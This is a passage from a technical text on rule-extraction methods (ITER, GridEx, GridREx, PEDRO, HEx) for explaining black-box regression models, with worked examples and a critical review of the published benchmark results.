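Sabbatini and colleagues ran these tests to show the advantages of their own method, GridEx, which scored 0.61 on the gas-turbine data. Some of their choices may have worsened ITER's results. They raised the step from the default of 0.05 to 0.1 so that ITER would need fewer iterations. This probably improved coverage within the limit of 600 iterations, but it also made the borders coarser, which could be why ITER scored 0.92 with four boxes on the artificial data while a CART tree with four leaves scored 0.99. The limit was also low for data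 with many inputs. At a step of 0.1, 600 iterations are enough to grow about six boxes across the full range of ten inputs.

The thresholds may have mattered even more. If ITER's errors roughly follow a bell curve, its MAE and R² imply that the network's outputs had a standard deviation of about 11 on the gas-turbine data, where the threshold was 15, and about 0.65 on the wine data, where it was 2. Thresholds that high let a box absorb regions with very different outputs, as the threshold of 7 did in the example model. On the other three real data sets, the threshold was well below the standard deviation by the same estimate. But lower thresholds would have produced more boxes, and ITER was already running out of iterations on the two data sets where it did worst.

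The published results include no run with the default step and a higher limit, so it is unclear how much of the poor fidelity comes from ITER and how much from its settings. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Untying Black Boxes with Clustering-Based Symbolic Knowledge Extraction*, still describe ITER as potentially slow to converge, with limited coverage and fidelity when there are many inputs, but this is not an independent assessment because Sabbatini is an author of both papers. Readers can check this by running ITER with other settings in *PSyKE*, a Python library of extraction methods.

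## Cutting the input space into a grid: GridEx

GridEx works in the opposite direction to ITER. It starts with one box around all the data, cuts it into a grid of equal boxes, and cuts again only the boxes in which the black box's outputs still vary too much. Sabbatini and colleagues designed it to cover every training input, which ITER often failed to do, and to avoid creating rules for regions without data.

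### The procedure

GridEx needs a trained regressor, the regressor's training inputs, and a few settings:

- n, the maximum number of rounds of cutting;
- p₁ to pₙ, the number of slices per variable in each round;
- θ, the largest standard deviation of the outputs that a finished box may have;
- m, the number of random queries to add to each box.

It then goes as follows:

1. Find the smallest box that contains all the training inputs.
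2. Cut each side of this box into p₁ equal slices. With k inputs, this makes p₁ᵏ boxes of equal size.
3. Discard every box that contains no training inputs.
4. Draw m random points in each remaining box and run them through the black box.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the black box's outputs in each box, using the training inputs and the random points together. A box at or below θ is finished.
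6. Merge finished boxes. Among all pairs of neighbours, find the pair that would have the smallest standard deviation as a single box, and join the two if the result is at most θ. Repeat until the best remaining pair exceeds θ.
7. Return to step 2 with each box that was above θ, using the next round's number of slices.
8. After n rounds, keep any boxes that are still above θ.
9. Turn each box into a rule that predicts the average output inside it.

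Sabbatini and colleagues give an example with two inputs, a threshold θ of 2, and 2, 3 and 2 slices per input in the three rounds. The first round makes four boxes. Two contain no data, one is finished because its standard deviation is 1.5, and one has a standard deviation of 2.1, so GridEx cuts it into nine. Five of the nine are empty, three are finished, and GridEx cuts the last into four, only one of which contains data. The five boxes left before merging cover 34% of the area. GridEx examines 17 boxes in total, whereas a grid with the finest slices everywhere would have 144.

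*Hypercube-Based Methods for Symbolic Knowledge Extraction* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2022) lists the goals of any method that divides the input space into boxes. The boxes should cover the whole space without overlapping, there should be few of them, and the outputs within each should be similar and easy to predict. No method can achieve all of this at once when there are many inputs, so in step 3 GridEx gives up some coverage by ignoring the parts of the space where there are no data.

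In the original 2021 pseudocode, step 4 adds m points to every box that contains data. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors* (Sabbatini and Calegari, 2022) gives a version for GridEx's successor that adds points only to boxes with fewer than m, bringing each up to m.

The 2021 pseudocode adds the random points to the data set that the next round uses to decide which boxes are empty. An implementation that followed it literally would discard almost no boxes after the first round. If a box holds 15 random points and GridEx cuts it into quarters, the chance that a given quarter contains none of them is 0.75¹⁵, or 1.3%. In the illustration, however, GridEx discards five of the nine boxes in the second round, so the test for emptiness presumably counts only training inputs.

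Because of step 8, θ is not a strict limit. A box that is still too varied after the last round becomes a rule anyway, and the rule list does not mark it as less reliable.

### The example model

On the example model, one round with two slices per variable divides the input space into four quarters. As before, we assume that x1 and x2 are uniform and independent and that sampling error is negligible. Within a quarter, the output depends only on x1 and is spread evenly over a range of 2, so its standard deviation is 2/√12 ≈ 0.58. The average outputs are 1 and 3 in the lower quarters and 7 and 9 in the upper ones.

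Whether GridEx merges two quarters depends on how their combined standard deviation compares with θ. Two quarters side by side have a combined range of 4 and a standard deviation of 4/√12 = 1.15. Two quarters on top of each other also include the jump, which adds 9 to the variance of 0.33 within each quarter and gives a standard deviation of √(0.33 + 9) = 3.06.

- With θ = 1.0, no pair can merge. Four rules remain, with a fidelity R² of 0.97 and an MAE of 0.5.
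- With θ = 1.2, the two lower quarters merge, and so do the two upper ones. The result is the familiar pair of rules that predict 2 and 8, with an R² of 0.87 and an MAE of 1.
- With θ = 3.3, the two halves merge as well, since the whole square has a standard deviation of 3.21. The only rule left is "predict 5", with an R² of 0.

The order of merging matters too. With θ = 3.1, any two neighbouring quarters can merge. A method that merged them in arbitrary order might join the two left quarters first and then the two right ones. Its rules would predict 4 when x1 is at most 0.5 and 6 otherwise, with an R² of only 0.10. GridEx always starts with the pair with the least spread, so it still finds the rules that predict 2 and 8.

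A smaller θ has no effect unless there are more rounds. With θ = 0.5 and one round, all four quarters are above the threshold, but GridEx keeps them because it has no round left to split them. A second round with two slices cuts each quarter into four. GridEx then merges the new boxes in pairs along x2, where the output doesn't change, which leaves eight rules with an R² of 0.99 and an MAE of 0.25.

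These results assume plenty of queries. In a region with little data, GridEx may have only the random points to use. Sabbatini and colleagues used m = 15, which gives two quarters 30 points between them, and the estimate of their joint standard deviation is then typically off by about 0.09. The true value of 1.15 is only 0.05 below the threshold of θ = 1.2, so the quarters may merge in one run and stay separate in the next. Sabbatini and colleagues found that m made little difference to their final results and recommend anything from 10 to 100. GridEx is still more repeatable than ITER, because chance affects only which boxes it cuts again or merges, not where it cuts them.

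### Choosing the threshold

Sabbatini and colleagues describe θ as a trade-off, in which small values give more rules and better predictions. For R², the trade-off has a simple form. A rule that predicts the average of its box has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the outputs in the box. If every box has a standard deviation of at most θ, the overall error is at most θ², and therefore

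R² ≥ 1 − θ²/σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of all the black box's outputs. For the example model, σ is 3.21. A θ of 1.2 guarantees an R² of at least 0.86, and the actual value is 0.87. The formula also works in reverse. Someone who wants an R² of at least 0.9 on this model should set θ to 3.21 · √0.1, or about 1.0.

The guarantee fails if GridEx runs out of rounds and keeps boxes above θ. It also assumes that the test inputs are distributed within each box like the points GridEx used to measure the outputs. This may not hold, because the random points fill the whole box while the data may be concentrated in one corner.

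For example, suppose the readings of the two sensors from earlier agree to within 0.1, and GridEx cuts the square into quarters. The lower right quarter, where x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is below it, contains only the few records close to the centre of the square. The black box returns about 2.1 for these records, but its outputs average 3 for random points from the whole quarter. With two records and 15 random points, the rule would predict about 2.9, which is 0.8 too high for the only inputs the machine ever produces in that quarter.

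If the sensors always agree exactly, the lower right and upper left quarters are empty, and GridEx discards them. Two rules remain:

- if x1 and x2 are both at most 0.5, predict 1;
- if x1 and x2 both exceed 0.5, predict 9.

These rules have an R² of 0.98 on the training inputs, the same as the rules that split on the wrong sensor, but they don't attribute the jump to the wrong sensor because each rule has conditions on both. They make no prediction when the sensors disagree. This is a reasonable summary of what the data support, although an operator can't tell from it which sensor causes the jump.

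### Where the cuts fall

The example model suits GridEx when p = 2, because the first cut falls exactly on the jump. GridEx spaces its cuts equally, regardless of where the output changes. With three slices per variable, the cuts are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the jump lies in the middle of the middle row.

With θ = 1.2, the three boxes in the bottom row merge into one, as do the three in the top row. The three middle boxes each contain outputs from both sides of the jump and have a standard deviation of about 3. After a single round, GridEx leaves these boxes unchanged, and they predict values such as 5, although the black box returns either about 2 or about 8 there.

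A second round with two slices would cut the middle boxes at 0.5 and solve the problem. But GridEx merges only boxes that come from the same parent box in the same round, so it couldn't merge the pieces of the middle row with the row above or below, even where the outputs are similar.

| Slices per round | Rules | Fidelity R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.62 | 1.67 |
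| 3, then 2 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

The black box and θ are the same in all three rows, yet five rules are much worse than two. A user who tried only three slices might conclude that the model is complicated. Sabbatini and Calegari mention the equal-size cuts as something to improve because they could cause serious problems with strongly asymmetrical data.

Outliers cause a similar problem. If the data include the faulty record from earlier, with x1 = 10, and GridEx uses two slices per round, it cuts x1 at 5, 2.5 and 1.25 before it reaches 0.625, the first cut that separates any of the normal records. That takes four rounds, but Sabbatini and colleagues recommend only one or two. The faulty record also gets its own rule, because a box with even one training input doesn't count as empty.

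### How the number of boxes grows

GridEx cuts every variable at once, so the number of boxes is p raised to the power of the number of inputs.

| Inputs | 2 slices | 3 slices | 4 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 256 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 65,536 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 1,048,576 |

Sabbatini and colleagues therefore advise two or three slices, with a second round if that isn't enough. Two rounds of two slices reach the same resolution as one round of four, but the second round cuts only the boxes whose error is still above θ. In their experiments, one round of four slices predicted no better than two rounds of two and produced far more boxes. Going beyond two rounds greatly increased the number of rules without improving the predictions much.

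Most of the boxes in the table would never become rules. GridEx keeps only boxes that contain at least one training input, so there can't be more rules than records. But if the data are spread out, many new inputs may fall outside the boxes it keeps. Suppose the example model has eight more inputs that have no effect on the output, all uniform and independent, and there are 400 training records. Two slices per variable make 1,024 boxes. On average, about 331 of them contain a record, and GridEx discards the other 693. A new input from the same distribution then has only a 32% chance of falling in a box that GridEx has kept.

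GridEx is exhaustive only for the training inputs, although Sabbatini and colleagues call it exhaustive by design. A new input gets an answer if it falls in a region that contains training inputs, which is likely when the data form clusters and unlikely when they are spread evenly across many dimensions.

Merging is of limited help. Two neighbours that differ only along an irrelevant input have similar outputs, so they can merge if both contain data. But the merged region must be a box, so an empty cell can block further growth. Running time is less of a concern. Sabbatini and Calegari report that GridEx finishes within a second when it makes fewer than ten boxes and takes up to a minute when it makes more than about 500.

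### Cutting relevant inputs more finely

The eight useless inputs do no harm if GridEx leaves them whole. Adaptive splitting tries to achieve this. The user gives each input a relevance score, scaled so that the highest is 1, and chooses a function that turns relevance into a number of slices. Sabbatini and colleagues suggest the following as a reasonable choice:

- one slice, which means no cut, for a relevance below 0.1;
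- two slices for a relevance between 0.1 and 0.65;
- three slices for anything higher.

They say that no function is best for every problem and recommend trial and error.

For the scores they use scikit-learn's *f_regression*, a function from a widely used Python library. They describe it as a step-by-step search that starts with the most strongly correlated input and keeps adding whichever input most improves a temporary regressor. But the documentation of scikit-learn describes something simpler. The function tests each input on its own, by computing its correlation r with the output and converting this into an F-score. For N records, the score is

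F = (N − 2) · r²/(1 − r²).

For the example model, r² is 0.13 for x1 and 0.65 for x2. After scaling, x2 has a relevance of 1 and x1 has 0.08. The eight irrelevant inputs would score close to 0, so adaptive splitting would remove them. It would also leave x1 unsplit, which is defensible because x1 accounts for little of the variance.

The suggested function then gives x2 three slices. The cuts miss the jump at 0.5, and GridEx ends up with three rules and an R² of 0.58. A second round cuts the middle strip into three equal slices, which still leaves 0.5 in the middle of a slice and gives five rules with an R² of 0.77. With two slices for x2, one round gives the pair of rules that scores 0.87. High relevance is a reason to cut an input, but it doesn't show how many cuts to make or where to make them.

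A more basic weakness is that correlation measures only straight-line relationships. An output that is high at both ends of an input's range and low in the middle can have a correlation of zero with that input. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, suggest fitting a curve to each input instead, which would catch that case. This would still miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. In one of their examples, four clusters of points sit at the corners of a square, with diagonally opposite clusters in the same class. Neither coordinate alone helps predict the class, but the two together determine it almost perfectly.

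The same thing can happen with a regressor. A model might output x3, plus 6 when exactly one of x1 and x2 exceeds 0.5, where all three inputs are uniform and independent. Neither x1 nor x2 is correlated with the output, because whatever the value of one, the model adds 6 half the time. With 10,000 records, x3 would have an F-score of about 93, while x1 and x2 would typically score about 1 by chance. After scaling, x3 has a relevance of 1, and the others have about 0.01.

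GridEx would then cut x3 into three slices and leave x1 and x2 whole, giving three rules with an R² of 0.008. Cutting x1 and x2 in half and ignoring x3 would give four rules with an R² of 0.99. More records make the mistake more certain, because the score of x3 grows with the number of records and the scores of x1 and x2 don't. The step-by-step search would not have helped either. Adding only x1 or only x2 to x3 does not improve the predictions, so the search has no basis for picking either one until it has both.

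A score based on queries avoids this problem. One can shuffle the values of one input across the records, run the altered records through the black box, and measure how much its outputs change. Shuffling x1 changes the output by 6 about half the time, or by 3 on average. Shuffling x3 changes it by 1/3 on average. x1 and x2 therefore correctly score nine times higher than x3. GridEx could use such a score, since Sabbatini and colleagues cite permutation importance, which also relies on shuffling, as one alternative to their own. As discussed earlier, shuffling creates unrealistic records when the inputs are correlated.

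### Results on six data sets

Sabbatini and colleagues tested GridEx on the same six data sets and neural networks as ITER, and GridEx had higher fidelity on all of them. The comparison with CART, which searches for the most useful position for each cut, is more informative. They limited the depth of each CART tree to twice the number of inputs, so that no path through the tree could have more conditions than a box, which has two bounds for each input.

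| Data set | Inputs | GridEx rules | Space covered | Test inputs without an answer | GridEx R² | CART leaves | CART R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 2 | 4 | 100% | 0% | 0.99 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Power plant | 4 | 18 | 93.8% | 0% | 0.96 | 15 | 0.96 |
| Airfoil noise | 5 | 38 | 43.2% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 13 | 9.7% | 0% | 0.98 | 40 | 0.99 |
| Gas turbine | 10 | 41 | 84.0% | 0% | 0.61 | 50 | 0.78 |
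| Wine quality | 11 | 12 | 13.0% | 0.1% | 0.46 | 15 | 0.71 |

The R² values measure fidelity to the network on test inputs. A tree covers the whole input space, so CART always has an answer.

On the energy data, GridEx's 13 rules cover less than a tenth of the input space, yet every test input falls inside one of them. The records must be concentrated in a few small regions, which GridEx found without using rules on the rest. The rules were also about as accurate as the network, with an MAE of 2.65 against the true values, compared with 2.70 for the network. But they give no prediction for the rest of the space, so someone who wants to know what the network would predict for an unusual building may well get no answer.

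GridEx did much worse on the gas-turbine and wine data, which have the most inputs. The choice of θ explains some of this. On the gas-turbine data, θ was 7 and the network's outputs had a standard deviation of about 11, by the estimate used earlier for ITER. The formula above guarantees an R² of about 0.60 for these values, and the rules scored 0.61. A smaller θ might have improved fidelity, but with more than 41 rules. On the wine data, θ was 1.0, higher than the estimated standard deviation of all the outputs (0.65), so it hardly restricted the boxes. The 12 rules probably depend more on where the data lie than on what the network predicts.

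CART was at least as faithful as GridEx on all six data sets. Their R² values, rounded to two decimals, are tied on the artificial and power-plant data, though CART had a slightly smaller MAE on the power-plant data (2.44 against 2.61). CART's lead may come from being able to put its cuts where the output changes and cut one variable at a time, while GridEx has to cut on a fixed grid. Sabbatini and colleagues instead attribute the lead to GridEx's constant predictions and CART's larger number of rules. Constant predictions can't explain it, because the leaves of a CART tree also predict constants, and the number of rules can't explain the power-plant result, where CART had three fewer.

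The settings also took a lot of manual work. GridEx used adaptive splitting on all five real data sets, with a different function for each. The relevance threshold for splitting an input ranged from 0.001 on the energy data to 0.2 on the airfoil data. On three of the data sets, the most relevant inputs were cut into four slices, despite the advice to use two or three. The paper mentions no separate validation data for choosing these settings. If they were chosen using the test results, the scores for GridEx are somewhat too high, and so are those for the trees if their size was chosen the same way.

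### Are shorter lists easier to read?

Sabbatini and colleagues conclude that GridEx gives more interpretable results than CART because its lists are usually shorter. GridEx's lists are shorter than CART's on four of the six data sets, the same length on the artificial data, and longer on the power-plant data.

This comparison mixes size with fidelity. Any method can produce a shorter list by being less faithful, and limiting the number of leaves is an easy way to shorten a tree. On the gas-turbine data, GridEx scored 0.61 with 41 rules and CART scored 0.78 with 50. Nine extra leaves seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, but the paper doesn't report a score for a tree with 41 leaves. GridEx compares best with CART on the energy data, where it scored 0.98 with 13 rules and CART scored 0.99 with 40 leaves. Even there, CART's MAE against the network was less than half of GridEx's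 (0.59 against 1.23), and a tree with 13 leaves might have done as well as GridEx.

A later experiment was a fairer test. Sabbatini and Calegari ran both methods on six other data sets, each with 12,100 records. They limited CART to four leaves so that the surrogates would be about equally readable, and used an automatic procedure to choose the settings for GridEx. The table gives MAEs against the black box, so lower is better.

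| Data set | Inputs | GridEx rules | GridEx MAE | CART MAE (4 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 14.7 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

CART was closer to the black box on three data sets, GridEx on two, and they tied on one. GridEx had one more rule than CART on five of the six, including the two where it was closer. These results give no sign that GridEx describes the black box better than a tree of similar size. However, four of the data sets have only one input, where both methods just cut a line into pieces. The experiment is therefore a weak test of GridEx's main claimed advantage, leaving out empty regions when there are many inputs.

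The 2021 comparison counts only rules, but Sabbatini and colleagues themselves wrote in 2023 that readability generally depends on both the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) cites the same two requirements from research on consumer decisions, under the name "cognitive simplicity".

Counting conditions could favour either method. In a tree with 50 leaves, the average path from the top to a leaf has at least five or six conditions. A GridEx rule for the gas turbine can have an interval for each of ten inputs, or 20 bounds. But a rule needs no interval for an input that adaptive splitting has left whole, so if only three inputs were cut, each rule would have at most three intervals. The paper doesn't report how many conditions the rules had.

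To find the prediction for one gas-turbine reading, a reader of the tree answers a handful of yes-or-no questions, while a reader of the GridEx list may have to check up to 41 rules. For an overview of the whole model, the list has the advantage that each rule can be read on its own and describes a region where there are data. Still, 41 rules and 50 leaves are both a lot to take in, and Sabbatini and colleagues didn't test either format on people.

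## Linear rules, full coverage and automatic tuning: GridREx, PEDRO and HEx

GridEx predicts a constant in each box, requires manually chosen settings, and makes no prediction for inputs outside its boxes. Federico Sabbatini and Roberta Calegari have worked on all three problems since 2022. Their method GridREx replaces the constants with formulas, their search procedure PEDRO chooses the settings, and the later HEx adds a default rule so that every input gets a prediction.

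### A formula in each box

GridREx cuts and merges boxes much as GridEx does, but it fits a linear formula to the black box's outputs in each box. Sabbatini and Calegari also made it stop cutting a box once the formula's MAE against those outputs is at most θ, instead of testing how much the outputs vary, as GridEx does. GridREx therefore doesn't need to cut a box where the outputs vary widely but linearly.

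On the example model, one round with two slices makes four quarters, and a formula fits each of them exactly. GridREx then joins the quarters side by side, still with no error. To join the lower and upper halves as well, it would need one formula for the whole square. The best one by least squares is 4·x1 + 9·x2 − 1.5, which has an MAE of 1.25 and an R² of 0.78. With any θ below 1.25, GridREx therefore stops at two rules:

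- if x2 is at most 0.5, predict 4·x1;
- if x2 exceeds 0.5, predict 4·x1 + 6.

These reproduce the black box exactly. At a θ of 1.25 or more, GridREx returns the single formula. The black box's output changes with x2 only at the jump, but the formula's coefficient of 9 for x2 suggests a steady rise.

Badly placed cuts cause the same confusion. With three slices per input, one round and a θ of 0.5, the jump runs through the middle row of boxes, and GridREx predicts 4·x1 + 27·x2 − 10.5 there. The five rules have an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.62 for GridEx with the same cuts, but three of them describe a steep slope that doesn't exist.

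Correlated inputs make the coefficients ambiguous too. If the two sensors always agree, then 4·x1, 4·x2 and 2·x1 + 2·x2 all fit the lower left quarter perfectly. GridREx adds random queries only to boxes with too few records, so in a well-filled box the data still fit all three formulas equally well. The scikit-learn routine it uses should return 2·x1 + 2·x2, because that has the smallest coefficients. This formula halves the effect of x1 and gives x2 an effect it doesn't have.

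The new threshold is easy to interpret because, if every box passes the test, the surrogate's MAE over all the points used is at most θ. But GridREx fits and tests each formula on the same points, so the measured error tends to be too low. With five inputs, a formula has six coefficients, so it can usually fit any six points exactly, whatever the black box does between them. With 12 points scattered randomly around a plane, the mean squared error on those points averages half the variance of the scatter. The minimum number of points per box should therefore matter more than it did for GridEx, although Sabbatini and Calegari describe its effect as negligible.

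### Results on the StairwAI data

Sabbatini and Calegari tested GridREx on the six data sets they had used to compare GridEx with four-leaf CART trees. The data come from StairwAI, an EU research project, and the outputs are costs, memory figures and times. Data sets 1 and 4 have five inputs and the others have one. In the table, the black box's MAE is measured against the true values, and the other scores are measured against the black box's predictions.

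| Data set | Black box MAE | GridREx rules | GridREx MAE | GridREx R² | GridEx MAE | ITER rules | ITER MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 14.6 | 76 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5 | 3.3 | 1.00 | 14.7 | 20 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 5 | 6.7 | 0.97 | 14.9 | 14 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 21.9 | 0.67 | 28.3 | 83 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.19 | 2.2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 15 | 1.3 |

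GridEx and CART performed about equally well with three to five rules. GridREx beat both on every data set, and on the first it cut GridEx's error by 90% with two fewer rules. Since GridREx and GridEx use the same kind of grid, most of that gain must come from the formulas.

GridREx clearly fails on data set 4. The black box predicts the true values with an MAE of 1.5, but GridREx's predictions differ from the black box's outputs by 21.9 on average and leave a third of the variance in those outputs unexplained. ITER comes slightly closer, but it needs 83 rules and gives no prediction for 9.6% of the test inputs. Sabbatini and Calegari nevertheless call GridREx the best extractor in all six cases, with the fewest rules and the best predictions. They don't report a longer GridREx rule list for this data set, so it's unclear whether more rules would have helped.

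The failure on data set 5 is easier to miss because an MAE of 1.8 looks small. The R² of 0.19 means the rules do little better than predicting a constant. The black box's R² against the true values is only 0.28, so there may not be much of a pattern to extract.

Two baselines are missing. A single linear formula for the whole input space would show whether the boxes help, and a tree with formulas in its leaves would show whether GridREx's grid is any better than a tree's freely placed cuts.

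### Is a formula as readable as a constant?

Sabbatini and Calegari measure readability by the number of rules, so three rules with formulas count as simpler than four with constants. But on data set 1 each formula has five coefficients and a constant, so the three rules contain 18 numbers, not counting any bounds on the inputs. A CART tree with four leaves contains seven numbers (three cut points and four constants), and one with eight leaves contains 15. They say that the larger tree can predict better than the smaller one but give no figures, so readers can't compare linear rules with a tree of similar length.

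Whether the formula or the tree is easier to use depends on the task. Predicting one output by hand takes five multiplications with the formula, while with the tree you only look up a constant. But the formula shows directly how the output responds to an input. In the example model, the term 4·x1 means that raising x1 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.4, whereas a constant rule's output doesn't change until x1 crosses into another box.

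Coefficients also need more care to interpret. Their size depends on the units, so an input measured in metres gets a coefficient 1,000 times larger than the same input in millimetres. As the sensors showed, a coefficient may also reflect a correlation in the data instead of the black box's behaviour. A short formula with two or three inputs seems a reasonable replacement for many rules with constant outputs. A formula with twenty inputs would be hard to call an explanation, however few rules there were.

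### Choosing the settings: PEDRO

PEDRO runs GridREx many times with different settings and compares the results. It can do the same for GridEx. It works as follows:

1. Draw up 25 ways of cutting. Two of them cut every input into two or three slices, and the other 23 use more slices for more relevant inputs. Remove duplicates, along with any that would make too many boxes (over three times as many as two slices per input).
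2. For each way of cutting, start with one round and a θ of 0.9 times the black box's MAE on the data. Raise θ by half of that MAE at a time, or by more when a step doesn't help.
3. Stop raising θ when only one rule is left, when the error has grown too much, or when several steps have brought no improvement.
4. Add another round of cutting and search again, as long as the drop in error outweighs the extra rules.
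5. Report the run with the fewest rules, the run with the smallest error, and the run with the best combined score.

To judge whether raising θ is worthwhile, PEDRO compares r₁ rules and an error of E₁ before the step with r₂ and E₂ after it, and computes

1 − r₂/r₁ + E₁/E₂.

The step counts as an improvement if this exceeds 1, that is, if r₂·E₂ is smaller than r₁·E₁. Halving the number of rules therefore counts as an improvement if the error less than doubles.

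The combined score is also a product, and lower is better:

score = E · ⌈2·r·t⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and the user sets t to control how much brevity matters. Because of the rounding, if t is 0.1, lists of one to five rules all have a factor of 1, so PEDRO would choose the one with the smallest error regardless of length. Four of the six GridREx lists in the table have five rules, which would fit a setting like this, but the paper doesn't report the value of t.

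Multiplying the number of rules by the error isn't an obvious way to weigh one against the other. When constant rules divide the example model's ramp into equal slices, doubling the number of rules halves the MAE, so the product stays the same. Without the rounding, PEDRO would have no basis for choosing among these rule sets.

A more serious problem is the starting threshold. Sabbatini and Calegari reason that a surrogate can't be much more accurate than the black box it copies, so smaller thresholds are pointless. That makes sense for accuracy but not for fidelity. Suppose again that the true quantity is 4·x1 and the black box has learned the jump by mistake. Its MAE is then 3, and PEDRO starts at a θ of 2.7. There GridREx merges everything into the single formula, and the search stops because only one rule is left. PEDRO never tries the exact two-rule surrogate, which would have exposed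 the mistake. The less accurate the black box is, the coarser the explanations PEDRO considers, so an auditor should also try smaller thresholds by hand.

Sabbatini and Calegari conclude that PEDRO outperforms tuning by human experts even with its default settings. Their tables contain no comparison between the two.

### Answers for inputs outside the boxes

Like GridEx, GridREx discards boxes without training inputs, so both can fail to give a prediction for a new input. Sabbatini and Calegari (2024), in *Achieving Complete Coverage with Hypercube-Based Symbolic Knowledge-Extraction Techniques*, propose a remedy that works with any list of boxes and adds no rules. An input inside a box still gets that box's prediction, and an input outside all of them gets the prediction of the nearest box.

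They measure the distance to a box in several ways. The one that takes the least computation uses the box's centre or the average position of the records in it, but the centre of a large box can be far away even when its edge is close. Others use the corners, the midpoints of the edges, or several points along every edge. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs, since a box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners and 5,120 edges. A simpler alternative ignores the boxes and either predicts the average output or uses a single linear formula fitted to all the data.

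None of these sampled points is necessary, because the exact distance is easy to calculate. If a box runs from aᵢ to bᵢ along input i, its distance d from a point x is given by

d² = Σ max(aᵢ − xᵢ, 0, xᵢ − bᵢ)²

An input within its interval adds nothing, and an input outside it adds the square of its distance from the interval. This takes one short calculation per input, even with hundreds of inputs. As with any distance, the inputs should first be put on comparable scales.

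On data from a power plant, with a random forest as the black box, an ITER surrogate with four rules covered only 58% of the test inputs and had an R² of 0.62 on those. Assigning the uncovered inputs to the box with the nearest centre gave an R² of 0.65 on the whole test set, so they were apparently no harder to predict. Predicting the overall average for them instead lowered the R² to 0.31. The various distance measures gave similar results, and Sabbatini and Calegari recommend one of those that need less computation. GridEx and GridREx already covered 99% of the test inputs, and extending them to the rest changed their scores by at most 0.01.

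These test inputs came from the same data set as the training inputs, and using the nearest box is much less accurate for unusual inputs. When the sensors always agree, GridEx's two rules predict 1 for two low readings and 9 for two high ones. If a sensor fails and the readings become x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.4, the nearest box is the upper one, so the surrogate predicts 9, while the black box returns 3.6. The surrogate puts half of the uncovered inputs on the wrong side of the jump. Without the extension, the operator would at least have known that no rule applied.

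### Nested boxes: HEx

HEx, short for Hierarchical EXtractor, builds full coverage into the extraction itself. Sabbatini and Calegari (2025), in *Hierarchical Knowledge Extraction from Opaque Machine Learning Predictors*, allow small boxes to lie inside larger ones. Where boxes overlap, the innermost has priority. With linear outputs, the method goes as follows:

1. Start with the smallest box around all the training inputs.
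2. Cut it into a grid, and add random queries to every new box that has too few points, including empty ones.
3. Merge neighbouring boxes as long as the joint MAE stays within θ.
4. Compare the error in each new box with the error in the rest of the box around it. Mark the new box for keeping only if its error is lower by more than 0.6·θ.
5. Cut each new box whose error is still above θ, up to a maximum depth. Compare later boxes with the nearest surrounding box that passed the test in step 4.
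6. List the boxes that passed, innermost first. If they miss any of the training data, add the starting box at the end.
7. Turn the last rule into a default that applies to everything else.

HEx queries empty boxes instead of discarding them, so it can separate the effects of the two sensors. In the lower right quarter, which contains no training data, random queries show that the output follows x1. HEx can then merge this quarter with the lower left one under the formula 4·x1, since 2·x1 + 2·x2 no longer fits. It ends up with the exact rules, which predict 4·x1 if x2 is at most 0.5 and 4·x1 + 6 otherwise.

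The drawback is the number of queries. Cutting each of ten inputs into three slices makes 59,049 boxes in the first round, and 15 queries per box add up to about 886,000. GridREx would skip most of those boxes.

The gain test in step 4 shortens the list by leaving difficult regions to a more general rule. Sabbatini and Calegari illustrate this with an example that has two inputs and a θ of 0.5. At a depth of one, HEx returns three rules with an average error of 0.73. At a depth of two, it cuts two of those boxes again but keeps only one new box inside each, where the error is much lower than around it. This gives five rules with an average error of 0.61.

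This can work badly when a difficult region needs its own rule. In the example model, with three slices per input, a θ of 0.5 and one round of cutting, HEx keeps the bottom row, where it predicts 4·x1, and the top row, where it predicts 4·x1 + 6. The boxes in the middle row contain the jump and have an MAE of 1.25, so they fail the gain test. For inputs there, HEx uses the default, which is the formula for the whole square.

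| Method | Rules | Fidelity R² | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridREx | 5 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| HEx | 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

HEx uses two fewer rules, but its MAE in the middle row is 2.25, partly because it fits the default formula to the entire square, including the rows that other rules already cover. Fitting it to the middle row alone would match GridREx's error with three rules. Alternatively, a second round with two slices would cut the middle row at the jump and make both methods exact, with eight rules each.

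Rule order also matters in HEx. A GridREx rule holds on its own, but a HEx rule holds only where no earlier rule applies, so a reader has to keep the first four rules in mind to understand the fifth.

### How HEx performed

For regression, Sabbatini and Calegari again used six StairwAI data sets, this time with decision trees up to 50 levels deep as the black boxes. They averaged the results over ten runs. The R² values probably measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the black box, since the black box has a score as well. CART had four leaves, while GridEx and GridREx had two rules each.

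| Data set | Black box R² | CART R² | GridEx R² | GridREx R² | HEx R² | HEx rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | −1.44 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2 |
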